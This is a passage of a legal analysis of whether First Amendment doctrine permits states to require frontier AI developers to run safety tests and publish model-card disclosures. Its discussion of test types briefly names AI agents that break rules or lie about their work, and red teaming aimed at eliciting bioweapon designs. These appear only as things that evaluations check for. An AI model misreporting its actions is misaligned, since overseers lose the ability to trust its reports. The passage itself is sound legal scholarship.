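*FAIR* also addressed speech required by a rule about conduct. Law schools that sent emails for other recruiters had to send them for the army too. The Court agreed that these emails were compelled statements but found them "plainly incidental" to the regulation of conduct. The test questions and score sheets that a testing law would require seem similar. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a school that sent no emails for other recruiters did not have to send any for the army, while a testing law would apply even to a developer that had never written a test.

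### Incidental burdens since 2025

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It admitted that it had never set out a clear framework for laws that regulate non-expressive activity but disproportionately burden people engaged in expression. A testing requirement for language model developers might be such a law, so courts could apply some First Amendment review even if testing expresses nothing.

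The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to keep the data of 170 million Americans away from China, a purpose unrelated to what anyone posted. In support, it noted that TikTok could not avoid the law by changing its speech. The government also cited the danger that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. The Court did not decide whether that second reason was content-based, because the record showed that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. A state legislature that worries about both bioweapons and "woke AI" would want a record showing that it would have passed its law over bioweapons alone.

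*TikTok* also helps states defend frontier AI laws, which depend heavily on forecasts. When the company argued that China was unlikely to demand its data, the Court answered that legislators may act on reasonable forecasts even when complete evidence is unavailable. But the Court was deferring to Congress on national security and stressed that its holding was narrow, so a state may get less deference.

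Five months later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The Court reasoned that states' power to keep children from material that is obscene for children includes the "ordinary and appropriate means" of using that power, such as asking for identification. It held that adults have a right to see the material but not to avoid the check, so the law burdened them only incidentally and intermediate scrutiny applied. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for three dissenters that the law burdened adults because of the content of what they wanted to see, which ordinarily calls for strict scrutiny, as Howe (2025) reported in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*.

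Under the majority's reasoning, a state that may forbid a company to supply working instructions for a nerve agent may also require the company to check whether its product supplies them. This is probably the best new argument for testing laws, but it works only if the state has the power to forbid the instructions. Texas could also point to decades of identity checks in shops, and no comparable tradition exists for language models.

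The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) then limited how much speech a state can regulate as conduct. Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, sued. Colorado argued that it was regulating professional treatment and only incidentally burdening speech. The Court rejected this argument 8–1, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026). The trade association NetChoice welcomed the ruling as the end of a "labeling game" in which states rename speech as conduct.

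*Chiles* is a serious problem for a state that restricts a model's answers and defends the restriction by calling the answers "capabilities", but it matters less for a duty to test. In *Chiles*, Colorado had restricted what a counselor could say to a client, whereas a developer that runs a required test can still say what it wants.

### Capability, behavior and slant

A test's purpose affects its legal position because of *O'Brien*'s third condition. The tests a law might require fall into three groups.

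| Kind of test | What evaluators might do | What they grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Ask for help with a biological weapon, or give the model a practice network to attack | Whether the help would work, or whether the model got in |
| Behavior | Give an AI agent a task and a rule, then ask it what it did | Whether it broke the rule or lied |
| Slant | Ask about abortion, immigration or the president | Whether the answers favor one side |

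Capability tests are the easiest to defend, because the state's concern is physical harm. In a cyberattack test, evaluators only check whether the model got into the network, so its choice of words hardly matters. Biologists grading a bioweapons test have to read the answers, but they judge whether the instructions would work, not whether they agree with an opinion.

Behavior tests would probably also survive a First Amendment challenge, because a rule such as "do not delete files without permission" is about actions. Tests for deception are harder to defend because someone has to decide what is true. Mark and Scher point out that in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. A typical deception test avoids this problem by comparing a model's account of its work with a log of what it did. A state would face a much greater legal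 risk if it graded a model as deceptive for taking what the state considers the wrong side of a dispute about vaccines or an election.

Tests for political slant are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Evaluators cannot grade political balance without some idea of what a balanced answer is, and if the law supplies that idea, the government is deciding which opinions are acceptable. Such a law would be content-based because it concerns particular subjects. It would usually be viewpoint-based too, since a developer could improve its score only by moving the model's answers toward what the law treats as balanced. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court repeated an older warning that dictating opinions makes a First Amendment violation "all the more blatant", as CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban* notes.

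A state would also have difficulty defending a mandatory test for political slant under *O'Brien*, which requires an interest unrelated to suppressing expression, because wanting a different mix of opinions is an interest in expression itself. In *Moody*, Texas defended its social media law as a way to correct platforms' bias against conservatives. The majority answered that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance.

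China has rules of this kind, which require AI systems to adhere to "socialist core values", and officials review the models' answers, as Paradis describes. One result was a leaderboard at Fudan University in Shanghai that ranked AI systems for "safety". An American court would have to examine what the evaluators were grading rather than rely on the word "safety".

"Bias" can also mean discrimination, which is easier to regulate. In *FAIR*, the Court explained that a law against racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct rather than speech, even though it may force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only." A test of whether a résumé-screening model rejects Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones likewise concerns decisions, unlike a test of how a chatbot discusses affirmative action.

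### The bioweapon test under SB 1047

Salib and colleagues examined a capability-testing requirement in June 2024, while California's legislature was still considering SB 1047. Under the version they discussed, the developer of a frontier model could certify that it had reasonably ruled out certain hazardous capabilities, such as enabling biological weapons that could cause mass casualties. Otherwise it had to take precautions against people using the model in those ways.

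The three professors imagined a regulation under the bill that required red teaming, in which experts use inventive prompts to try to make a model misbehave. The model would fail if the experts got it to design a new bioweapon. The developer would then have to block such requests or shelve the model until safety methods improved.

The professors argue that this regulation would be constitutional even if it kept some models off the market. Preventing mass casualties is a substantial interest, since courts have accepted much smaller ones, such as preventing petty crime. The regulation would not target any idea, and it would burden only hazardous capabilities. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They would expect a court to strike down a sham version, such as one in which California rejected every certification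 unread or deliberately set a standard that no developer could meet.

The comparison with fire is weak because a weapon design does harm only after somebody reads it and follows it, while a fire spreads whether or not anyone understands it. A rule about weapon designs therefore resembles the laws that *O'Brien* distinguished, in which the government fears the communication itself. A challenger could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a federal ban on giving foreign terrorist groups material support, including some kinds of advice. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to that ban but upheld it. In *Paxton*, the Court called this the only time it had found that a law both triggered and passed strict scrutiny under the First Amendment. A state defending a bioweapon rule could therefore win even under strict scrutiny, although the Court in *Humanitarian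 Law Project* relied partly on the executive branch's judgment about national security, which a state cannot so easily invoke.

Even Paradis, one of the opponents, accepts that existing cases would support banning AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs or arranging a murder for hire.

The professors' example also includes a penalty for failing, and making release depend on a test result raises further problems. A duty only to carry out the red teaming and keep the results would burden expression much less than the regulation they defend.

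### Whether grading text regulates content

Challengers could use *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, in which Salib (2024) writes that effective safety rules must "by technical necessity" include limits on what AIs may "say". Salib argues that outputs are not speech, but a judge who disagreed might still accept his point about safety rules. On this view, a bioweapon test is content-based because its questions are about one subject and the grade depends on the words in the answer.

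The Supreme Court's billboard case shows that a rule is not content-based merely because someone must read the speech to apply it. A law can also select models for testing by computing power, regardless of their output. The observation in *TikTok* about avoiding a law by changing one's speech suggests distinguishing the duty to test from the consequences of failing. A developer cannot escape the duty by changing its model's output, so the duty itself looks content-neutral, but it can often escape the consequences that way, usually by training the model to refuse. The objection is therefore weak against a duty to test and considerably stronger against a rule about what a developer must do after a bad result.

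### Whether testing compels a company to create information

Challengers can also object that a testing law makes a company produce information that would not otherwise exist. *Sorrell* described the creation of information as speech, and *FAIR* confirmed that compelled statements of fact can violate the First Amendment. A developer may prefer not to have a record of its model's high score on a virology test, because someone who sues the company could demand to see it.

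But the classic compelled speech cases involved messages that other people would see. States had made schoolchildren salute the flag in class and drivers display a motto on their license plates. Outsiders don't see a test score that stays in a company's files. Ordinary regulations often require private records like this, including measurements of noise on a factory floor. In *O'Brien*, the Supreme Court used a tax law against destroying books and records as an obvious example of a rule that does not abridge speech.

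This answer assumes that the model being tested is not itself speech. Suppose a state ordered newspapers to grade every investigative article for its danger to the public before printing it, but let them keep the grades secret. Most judges would probably see that order as regulating speech, not just office procedure. A developer could make the same complaint if it persuaded a court to treat its model as an edited compilation, as Paradis does. The answer is also weaker when a developer must record judgments rather than measurements, because a duty to write down whether the remaining risk is acceptable may require it to state an opinion.

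### Drugs, pesticides and cars

Federal law has long required companies to test dangerous products. A drug company must run controlled trials to show that a new drug is safe and effective. A pesticide maker must give the Environmental Protection Agency toxicity data before selling its product. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, many of which describe crash tests, and the government later buys and tests some cars.

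Companies in these industries have often used the First Amendment to challenge limits on what they may say about their products. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), for example, pharmacies defeated a federal ban on advertising certain custom-made drugs. Companies have not challenged duties to test in the same way. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto argued that the government's use of its pesticide data took its property, not that the law made it speak.

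Testing duties could still be challenged despite this history, but a judge would hesitate to adopt a theory that put drug trials in doubt. The majority in *Paxton* reasoned similarly when it declined to apply strict scrutiny, partly because that standard would have threatened long-accepted identity checks in shops.

The comparison is limited because toxicologists examine tissue and crash engineers examine dummies, and neither evaluates language. It is most convincing for a test whose result is a physical or technical fact, such as the attack on a practice network. It gives almost no support to a test of political slant.

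### What the current state laws require

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't specify which tests developers must run. Each developer chooses its own tests, and the state can then hold the developer to the safety framework it published. AB 2013 requires no testing.

This approach avoids most of the objection about content, because a company can hardly complain that the state chose the viewpoint of a test the company designed. But it also ties testing to a duty to publish, which is easier to challenge. If a court blocked the duty to publish, there might be no plan left to enforce, and the duty to test could disappear too, unless the court kept the duty to write and follow a plan. A legislature that cares most about testing would be safer requiring it in a separate section.

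## Choosing the legal test for a compelled business disclosure

An order to publish a test result compels speech, even if the order to run the test does not. A state could defend the order as a rule about conduct, but the Supreme Court has seldom upheld a law on that ground, according to *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, a survey by the Congressional Research Service. A state that wants to avoid strict scrutiny therefore usually argues that the required statement is commercial speech. If a court agrees, it must then choose between the *Central Hudson* test and the more lenient *Zauderer* review.

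### Whether the statement is commercial speech

The Supreme Court's narrowest definition of commercial speech is speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", such as an offer to sell a laptop for $900. The Court was more flexible in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), which concerned pamphlets that a condom maker had mailed to the public. Although some of the pamphlets discussed sexually transmitted disease at length, the Court treated them as commercial speech because they were advertisements, they mentioned particular products and the company had an economic motive for sending them.

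Both definitions assume that a company has chosen to speak. They are awkward to apply to a law that makes a company publish a report, because there may be no advertisement to examine. The Ninth Circuit faced this problem in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug makers to file a report when a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price has risen by 10 percent or more in a year. The report must include the company's profit on the drug and the factors behind the increase, and the state puts most of it online. The majority looked at the kind of information required and held that product-specific economic information about drugs on the market is commercial speech. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, accepted the duties to report prices and sales revenue, but he thought that explaining a pricing strategy was not commercial speech and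 that this duty could not survive strict scrutiny.

xAI has no drugs to sell, but it asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), its lawyers argue that courts may relax their review only when a company is already advertising or selling something. On their view, a law that makes a silent company speak should face strict scrutiny. They add that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning has no limit. A state could make Hermès explain how it picks the customers who may buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work. The Goldman example is unfair, because those hours are not information about a product. The Hermès example is harder to answer, and the majority's definition probably does cover it. A state would then have to rely on the next stage of the analysis to explain why it could not demand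 such details from everyone.

A model card fits the Ninth Circuit's definition of commercial speech fairly well, since it describes a product that customers can buy. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013's data summaries as commercial speech for a similar reason. The argument is weaker if a developer gives its model away, and weaker still if it uses the model only internally, because no customer is then choosing a product. The subject of a report can also matter. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat certain reports by online companies about harmful content as commercial speech.

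### The *Central Hudson* test

In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It kept the ban after the shortage ended, to save energy, and one of the companies sued. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court asked four questions.

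1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of misleading claims? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the rule directly advance that interest?
4. Is the rule no more extensive than necessary?

The ban passed the first three parts of the test. Selling electricity is lawful, saving energy is a substantial interest, and the Court accepted that advertising increases demand. The ban failed the fourth part because it also covered advertisements for efficient equipment, such as heat pumps, that might have reduced consumption. As a milder alternative to the ban, the Court suggested that New York could require the advertisements to include information about efficiency and cost. In 1989 the Court relaxed the fourth part, which now requires only a reasonable fit between the rule and the interest.

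The test suits limits on advertising better than it suits disclosure laws. Its first question, for instance, is about speech a company wants to publish. When the state writes the message, a judge is more likely to ask whether the state's words are misleading.

### The *Zauderer* test

Five years later, in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered newspaper advertisements by an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer. One offered to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. It included a drawing of the device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined Zauderer on several grounds. The Court rejected most of them, including a ban on illustrations. But it upheld a rule requiring such advertisements to warn clients that they might owe court costs if they lost, because many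 readers would not know the difference between fees and costs.

The Court reasoned that the law protects commercial speech mainly because the information is valuable to consumers. An advertiser therefore has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a fact. A required disclosure has to meet these conditions:

- It is purely factual and uncontroversial. In *Zauderer* the facts concerned the terms on which a service was available.
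- It is reasonably related to the government's interest, which in that case was preventing deception.
- It is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. A very long disclaimer, for example, might deter a business from advertising at all.

In practice, *Zauderer* differs from *Central Hudson* mostly in what the government must prove. The Court did not require Ohio to survey readers to show that they misunderstood the advertisement, because the risk was obvious. Ohio also did not have to show that it had chosen the narrowest possible rule.

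### What *Milavetz* and *NIFLA* changed

In *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), a law firm challenged a federal rule requiring firms that advertise help with debt to identify themselves in those advertisements as debt relief agencies and to say that they help people file for bankruptcy. The firm asked for the *Central Hudson* test, but the Court applied *Zauderer* because the rule required information rather than forbidding it. The government did not have to prove that the firm's advertisements had misled anyone, which helps states. But the Court also described the rule as a remedy for "inherently misleading" advertisements, and companies now quote those words to argue that *Zauderer* applies only to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements.

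*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) helped challengers more. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a telephone number. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could have advertised its services itself.

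Unlicensed centers had to say that they were unlicensed. The Court did not decide whether *Zauderer* governed this second notice, because California would have lost anyway. The state had shown only a hypothetical risk that women would be misled. The notice was also burdensome, because a center that put up a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add 29 words about its license, in as many as 13 languages in some places.

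The Court also said it was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings, or of purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Defenders of disclosure laws often cite this statement.

### Three views of how far *Zauderer* reaches

On the broadest view, *Zauderer* covers any factual, uncontroversial disclosure about a business's goods or services, and the government's purpose may be health, safety or simply better-informed buyers. The full D.C. Circuit adopted this view in 2014 and overruled its earlier cases that had required a risk of deception. The Second, Fifth and Ninth Circuits have also applied *Zauderer* to laws with purposes other than preventing deception. The Knight Institute's request for a relaxed standard in the AB 2013 appeal also fits this view.

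Other judges treat *Zauderer* as an exception within the *Central Hudson* framework. They first ask whether a disclosure qualifies for the exception, and apply the full *Central Hudson* test if it does not. As Sokhansanj and Arnold point out, some courts skip that question by starting with *Central Hudson* and upholding the law if it passes. The Ninth Circuit did this with Oregon's drug reports, and again in November 2026 with part of a climate reporting law in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains. Judge Bernal also chose *Central Hudson* for AB 2013. The broad view and the exception view can lead to the same result in many cases. They differ most when a state has a plausible reason for a disclosure but little evidence that it works.

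On the narrowest view, *Zauderer* applies only when the state is correcting misleading advertising. xAI takes this position, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued in a New York case that strict scrutiny applied and *Zauderer* could not apply. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) relies on a dissent by Judge Janice Rogers Brown in the D.C. Circuit's 2014 case. It argues that governments have always had the power to fight fraud, and that the Supreme Court relaxed its usual rules only because requiring a disclaimer is a mild way to use that power. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this narrow view a minority position.

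The narrow view has a basis in the Supreme Court's decisions, since *Zauderer* and *Milavetz* both involved advertisements that might mislead. But the reasoning in *Zauderer* applies more broadly. If an advertiser has little interest in hiding a fact, it has just as little when the fact concerns safety. The Court's reassurance in *NIFLA* did not mention deception, and xAI concedes in a footnote to its brief that health and safety warnings may qualify. In *Moody*, the Court also told lower courts to apply *Zauderer*'s question about undue burden to rules requiring platforms to explain why they had removed a post, even though those rules did not correct any advertisement.

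xAI also overstates its support among lower courts. Its brief quotes the D.C. Circuit as saying that the Supreme Court "emphatically" confined *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertising. The D.C. Circuit's sentence said only that *Zauderer* is confined to advertising, and the same court had rejected a deception requirement the year before. A limit to advertising would still matter for AI companies, though, because a safety report on a website is not obviously an advertisement.

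The narrow view would require far more evidence from states. In *Sanchez*, California said that its climate law would counter misleading environmental claims, but the judges found that the record did not support this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Under the narrow view, that lack of support would rule out *Zauderer*. A state could still rely on *Zauderer* against an AI developer that had advertised its model as safe, but not against one that had made no such claim.

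The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on *Zauderer*'s reach in 2025 or 2026, but it may soon have the chance. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Moody* that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer*. In February 2026, the drug makers' trade association asked the Court to review the Oregon ruling, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On June 22, the Court asked the Solicitor General for the federal government's opinion. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the Court hears 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which it makes this request. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December.

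Even a ruling in that case might leave *Zauderer* unsettled, because the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's law without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. The PhRMA (2026) petition mainly argues that the Ninth Circuit wrongly extended intermediate scrutiny to every reporting duty about a particular product, and that it wrongly accepted the goal of correcting "information asymmetries" (sellers knowing more than buyers) as enough to justify the law. Every disclosure law gives buyers information that sellers already have, so a ruling for PhRMA on the second point could make most such laws harder to defend, including those for AI models.

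### Labels, warnings and corporate reports

Seven rulings from three appeals courts show how these tests work in practice.

| What the company had to disclose | Court and year | Free speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered | D.C. Circuit, 2014 | Failed |
| Whether its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" | D.C. Circuit, 2014 and 2015 | Succeeded |
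| The health effects of smoking, with large color pictures | Fifth Circuit, 2024 | Failed |
| Why it had bought back its own shares | Fifth Circuit, 2023 | Failed |
| That carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines | Ninth Circuit, 2019 | Failed |
| That acrylamide in food is known to the state to cause cancer | Ninth Circuit, 2022 | Succeeded at an early stage |
| That one agency considers glyphosate, a weedkiller, a probable cause of cancer | Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Succeeded |

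The D.C. Circuit dropped the deception requirement in the meat label case. Nobody disputed where the animals came from, and the court accepted that many shoppers want to know and that the label could help during an outbreak of food poisoning. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge there, agreed with the result but did not accept consumers' curiosity as a sufficient reason, because it would justify any disclosure. He relied instead on the long history of laws that use origin labels to support American farmers and manufacturers. He now sits on the Supreme Court, where a state defending an AI disclosure might need a stronger reason than public curiosity to persuade him.

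Congress passed the law behind the conflict minerals rule because armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were financing themselves by selling metals such as tin and gold. Companies had to trace the metals in their products and, if they could not clear a product, say so in a public report, using the phrase in the table. The D.C. Circuit held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the report was not advertising. The court added that the phrase was also controversial, because "conflict free" suggested that a company without the label shared moral responsibility for a war, which the company might reasonably deny.

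The D.C. Circuit struck down a set of picture warnings for cigarettes in 2012, but the Fifth Circuit, often thought the most conservative appeals court, upheld a newer set in 2024. The newer warnings cover the top half of each side of a pack. The tobacco companies argued that the pictures were meant to shock people, but the judges said a picture can provoke emotion and still be accurate. In the buyback case, the Fifth Circuit held that a company's reason for its own decision was a factual matter. It later threw out the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, but because the agency had not properly weighed the costs and benefits or answered objections.

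Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more cautious about disclosures that undercut a company's message by implying that its product is harmful than about disclosures that explain how the product works. This fits the meat labels and the two cancer warnings, but not the cigarette warnings, which disparage the product about as strongly as a label can, or the phone notice, which discouraged people from using a phone in the ordinary way. The certainty of the facts explains more of the results. Nobody can seriously dispute that smoking causes cancer or that a steer was born in Canada. But certainty does not explain the conflict minerals case, where the objection was to the moral judgment that the phrase implied.

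### How scientific disagreement came to count as controversy

The Court in *Zauderer* had no reason to define "uncontroversial", since nobody disputed that clients might owe court costs. In *The Demise of Zauderer*, Stenz (2019) says that other courts had looked only at whether a required statement was true, until *NIFLA* established that even an indisputable fact could fail the test. The conflict minerals case was a partial exception to the earlier approach. In *The "Uncontroversial" Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures*, Fowler describes the standard as unsettled and says one reason it causes trouble is that regulators often want a warning both to inform people and to change what they buy.

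*NIFLA* concerned a political and moral dispute, and the Ninth Circuit at first read the decision as being about such disputes. Berkeley, California, required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines for radio-frequency exposure. The industry's trade association objected that the notice implied a scientifically unproven health danger. The court upheld the notice in 2019 because it was literally true and did not make shops take sides in "a heated political controversy".

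Three years later, the court considered warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when people roast coffee or fry potatoes. California had listed it as a cause of cancer, largely because of animal studies, and sellers who omitted a warning could face private lawsuits. Studies of people who ate such food had not shown the same danger. Without choosing a definition of "controversial", the Ninth Circuit held that the scientific debate made the warning controversial under any definition. It also thought an ordinary shopper would misunderstand "known to the State of California to cause cancer", because California's law used "known" in a technical sense.

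The glyphosate case went further. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified the chemical as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and most other regulators disagreed. California eventually proposed a notice that gave both positions. Each statement in it was true, but the court still found the notice controversial and misleading, because it gave too much weight to a view few authorities shared. The notice then failed the *Central Hudson* test, since California could have spread the same message in its own advertising.

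The phone and glyphosate notices had different results in court, but both accurately reported what a public body had said, and in both cases scientists disagreed about the underlying danger. The rulings are compatible only because no one disputed what the federal phone guidelines said, while the cancer agency's conclusion was itself in dispute. A lawyer drafting an AI warning could not count on a court to draw the same distinction. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit defined a statement as "controversial" if there is a good-faith scientific dispute about its truth or if it is part of a live political or moral debate. That year it also blocked Texas from requiring pornographic websites to post health warnings about addiction and brain development.

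Businesses are now trying to extend the idea again. Texas requires a warning on packaged food that contains any of 44 ingredients, stating what authorities in places such as Australia and Canada think of them. A district court struck down the law, and the state has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Fifth Circuit to Keep Texas from Forcing Deceptive Warning Labels* (2026). In its brief there, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that a government message is controversial whenever it is meant to discourage a sale. That argument is too broad, because it would make every cigarette warning controversial. In New York, the National Retail Federation (2026) has attacked a notice telling shoppers that an algorithm used their personal data to set a price, arguing that the notice is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. A Second Circuit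 ruling on that argument could decide which test applies in a challenge to the RAISE Act.

This history matters for frontier AI because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how it might happen and which tests would give warning of it. If any serious scientific disagreement makes a statement controversial, a state cannot use *Zauderer* to make a developer warn the public that its model might cause mass casualties. States would be unable to rely on *Zauderer* when warnings are most useful, before the evidence is complete, and an industry would benefit from paying experts to prolong a dispute. But it is a serious imposition to make a company tell its customers something that the company and many scientists believe is false, and the state can always issue the warning in its own name.

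The subject of the disagreement matters a great deal, because two researchers can disagree about whether AI will help terrorists build a biological weapon and still agree on how many questions a model answered correctly.

### One test score under each test

Suppose a state requires a developer to include this sentence in the model card for a model it sells: "On 300 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with viruses, this model answered 62 percent correctly." The state's reasons are that customers should know what they are buying and that outside scientists can use the scores to identify models that need a closer look.

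**Strict scrutiny** applies if a judge decides that the sentence is not commercial speech. The state must then show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest, but helping customers compare products probably is not. The developer would argue that it could send the score to a regulator in confidence, or that the state could test the model itself and publish the result, much as California could have advertised its own clinics in *NIFLA*. The state could fairly reply that its staff might have access only to the public version of the model, which refuses dangerous questions, while the developer can test a version without those refusals. But that would only justify requiring the developer to give the state the score, not requiring it to show the public, so the requirement would probably fail.

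***Central Hudson*.** Both of the state's interests are substantial. The dispute would be about whether the sentence directly advances them, and the state would need evidence that it does. It would help if hospitals or software companies testified that they compare such scores before choosing a model, or if the state could cite a case in which outside scientists caught a developer's mistake. The developer could reply that 62 percent means nothing to a reader who doesn't know how human virologists do on the same questions, so a well-drafted law would require that comparison too. The last part of the test is easier for the state, because the developer already has the number and can report it in one line. With a decent record, the requirement would probably survive.

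Under ***Zauderer***, the requirement should pass. The sentence states a fact, that the model answered 186 of the 300 questions correctly. It is also uncontroversial if the judge looks at what it states, as the Ninth Circuit did with Berkeley's phone notice. The developer would cite the acrylamide case and argue that readers will take the score as a warning about biological weapons, which is a disputed matter. That argument is fairly weak because the sentence draws no conclusion about danger. The score is also reasonably related to informing customers and costs almost nothing to publish.

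A judge who holds the narrow view would reach these questions only if the developer had advertised something misleading, such as that its model contained no useful information about viruses. Otherwise the judge would have to apply *Central Hudson* or, if xAI is right about silent companies, strict scrutiny.

The wording could also change the result. If the state replaced the score with "This model may help people make biological weapons", the developer could call experts to dispute the claim, and a court in the Ninth Circuit would probably refuse to apply *Zauderer*. Attributing the claim to a government agency might not help, since California's glyphosate notice named its sources and still failed.

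## Separating factual disclosures from compelled opinions about risk

A safety report on a frontier model usually mixes measurements, such as a score on a virology test, with judgments, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable. States can compel companies to publish measurements much more easily than judgments. The most detailed guidance on telling the two apart comes from three Ninth Circuit rulings on California laws, two from 2024 about online services and one from November 2026 about climate reporting. Each ruling decided only whether to block a law while the lawsuit continued, and none of them binds judges in New York or Illinois.

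### Platforms' definitions of hate speech

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to report to the state attorney general twice a year. Each company had to say whether its terms of service defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. It had to provide any such definitions and describe its policies on each kind. It also had to report figures such as how many posts it had flagged in each category, how many it had removed or demoted, and how often it reversed a decision on appeal. A company that left out or misstated something important could owe up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

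X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued, but the trial judge refused to block the law. He applied the lenient *Zauderer* test, reasoning that companies only had to identify policies they already had and did not have to adopt any of the state's categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed his decision.

Judge Milan Smith wrote for a unanimous panel that the reports were not commercial speech. They were not advertisements and did not propose a transaction, and companies had no economic reason to write them. Companies also had to restate their practices "in language prescribed by the State", and so reveal their opinions on subjects such as racism and misinformation. Smith gave posts about election fraud as one example. A company that tells the state whether it treats such posts as misinformation is taking a position in a political dispute,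 even if its rules already stated that position.

California argued that AB 587 only required transparency about a product. Smith replied that it matters what a company has to be transparent about. If any information that might sway a customer were commercial speech, he wrote, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations.

The reports therefore faced strict scrutiny. California did not argue that they could pass it, so the ruling gives little idea of how a better-defended reporting requirement would do. The court briefly suggested alternatives, such as having a company say whether it moderated a kind of content without defining that content, or publish a sample of removed posts.

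The court blocked the requirement to report figures along with the requirement to report definitions. The number of posts a company removed last month is a fact, but to count its "hate speech" removals, the company must decide what hate speech is. The court left open whether California could still require companies to file their terms of service or describe how software and human reviewers enforce them. It also distinguished disclosure rules in Texas and Florida, which covered moderation in general and did not single out controversial subjects.

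In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024), the law professor Eric Goldman observed that the Supreme Court had increasingly signaled a different approach, treating all speech that the government compels from companies as commercial. If the Court adopted it, reports like these would escape strict scrutiny but would probably still face the *Central Hudson* test, because they are controversial.

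### Assessments of harm to children

The same three judges heard a second case on the same day in July 2024, about California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which covers businesses whose online services children are likely to use. Before offering a new service, a business had to assess the risks to children from the way it managed data. The assessment had to answer eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content" and whether the service had features meant to prolong its use. The business then had to plan how to reduce the risks before any child used the service. It also had to give the attorney general the assessment on request.

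California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act resembles a frontier AI law more closely than AB 587 does, because it required companies to assess a product before release and plan how to make it safer. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the Ninth Circuit kept the assessment requirement on hold because it made businesses give opinions about what could harm children. The requirement also made them act as "censors for the State", because a business that identified harmful content then had to reduce children's exposure to it.

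At oral argument, California said that a company could estimate how likely children were to see harmful material without deciding what was harmful. Smith thought this was impossible. The state had given the example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more material on the subject. Smith reasoned that a company could not tell whether that was a risk without judging which material about eating disorders harms children. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that material that might distress a child includes mental health advice and news about school shootings.

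Smith held that the First Amendment applied even though the assessments were confidential. He accepted that confidentiality reduced the burden on companies but noted that secret reports might do little to inform the public. Applying strict scrutiny, he listed measures that would restrict speech less, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters, teaching families to use them and relying on existing criminal laws.

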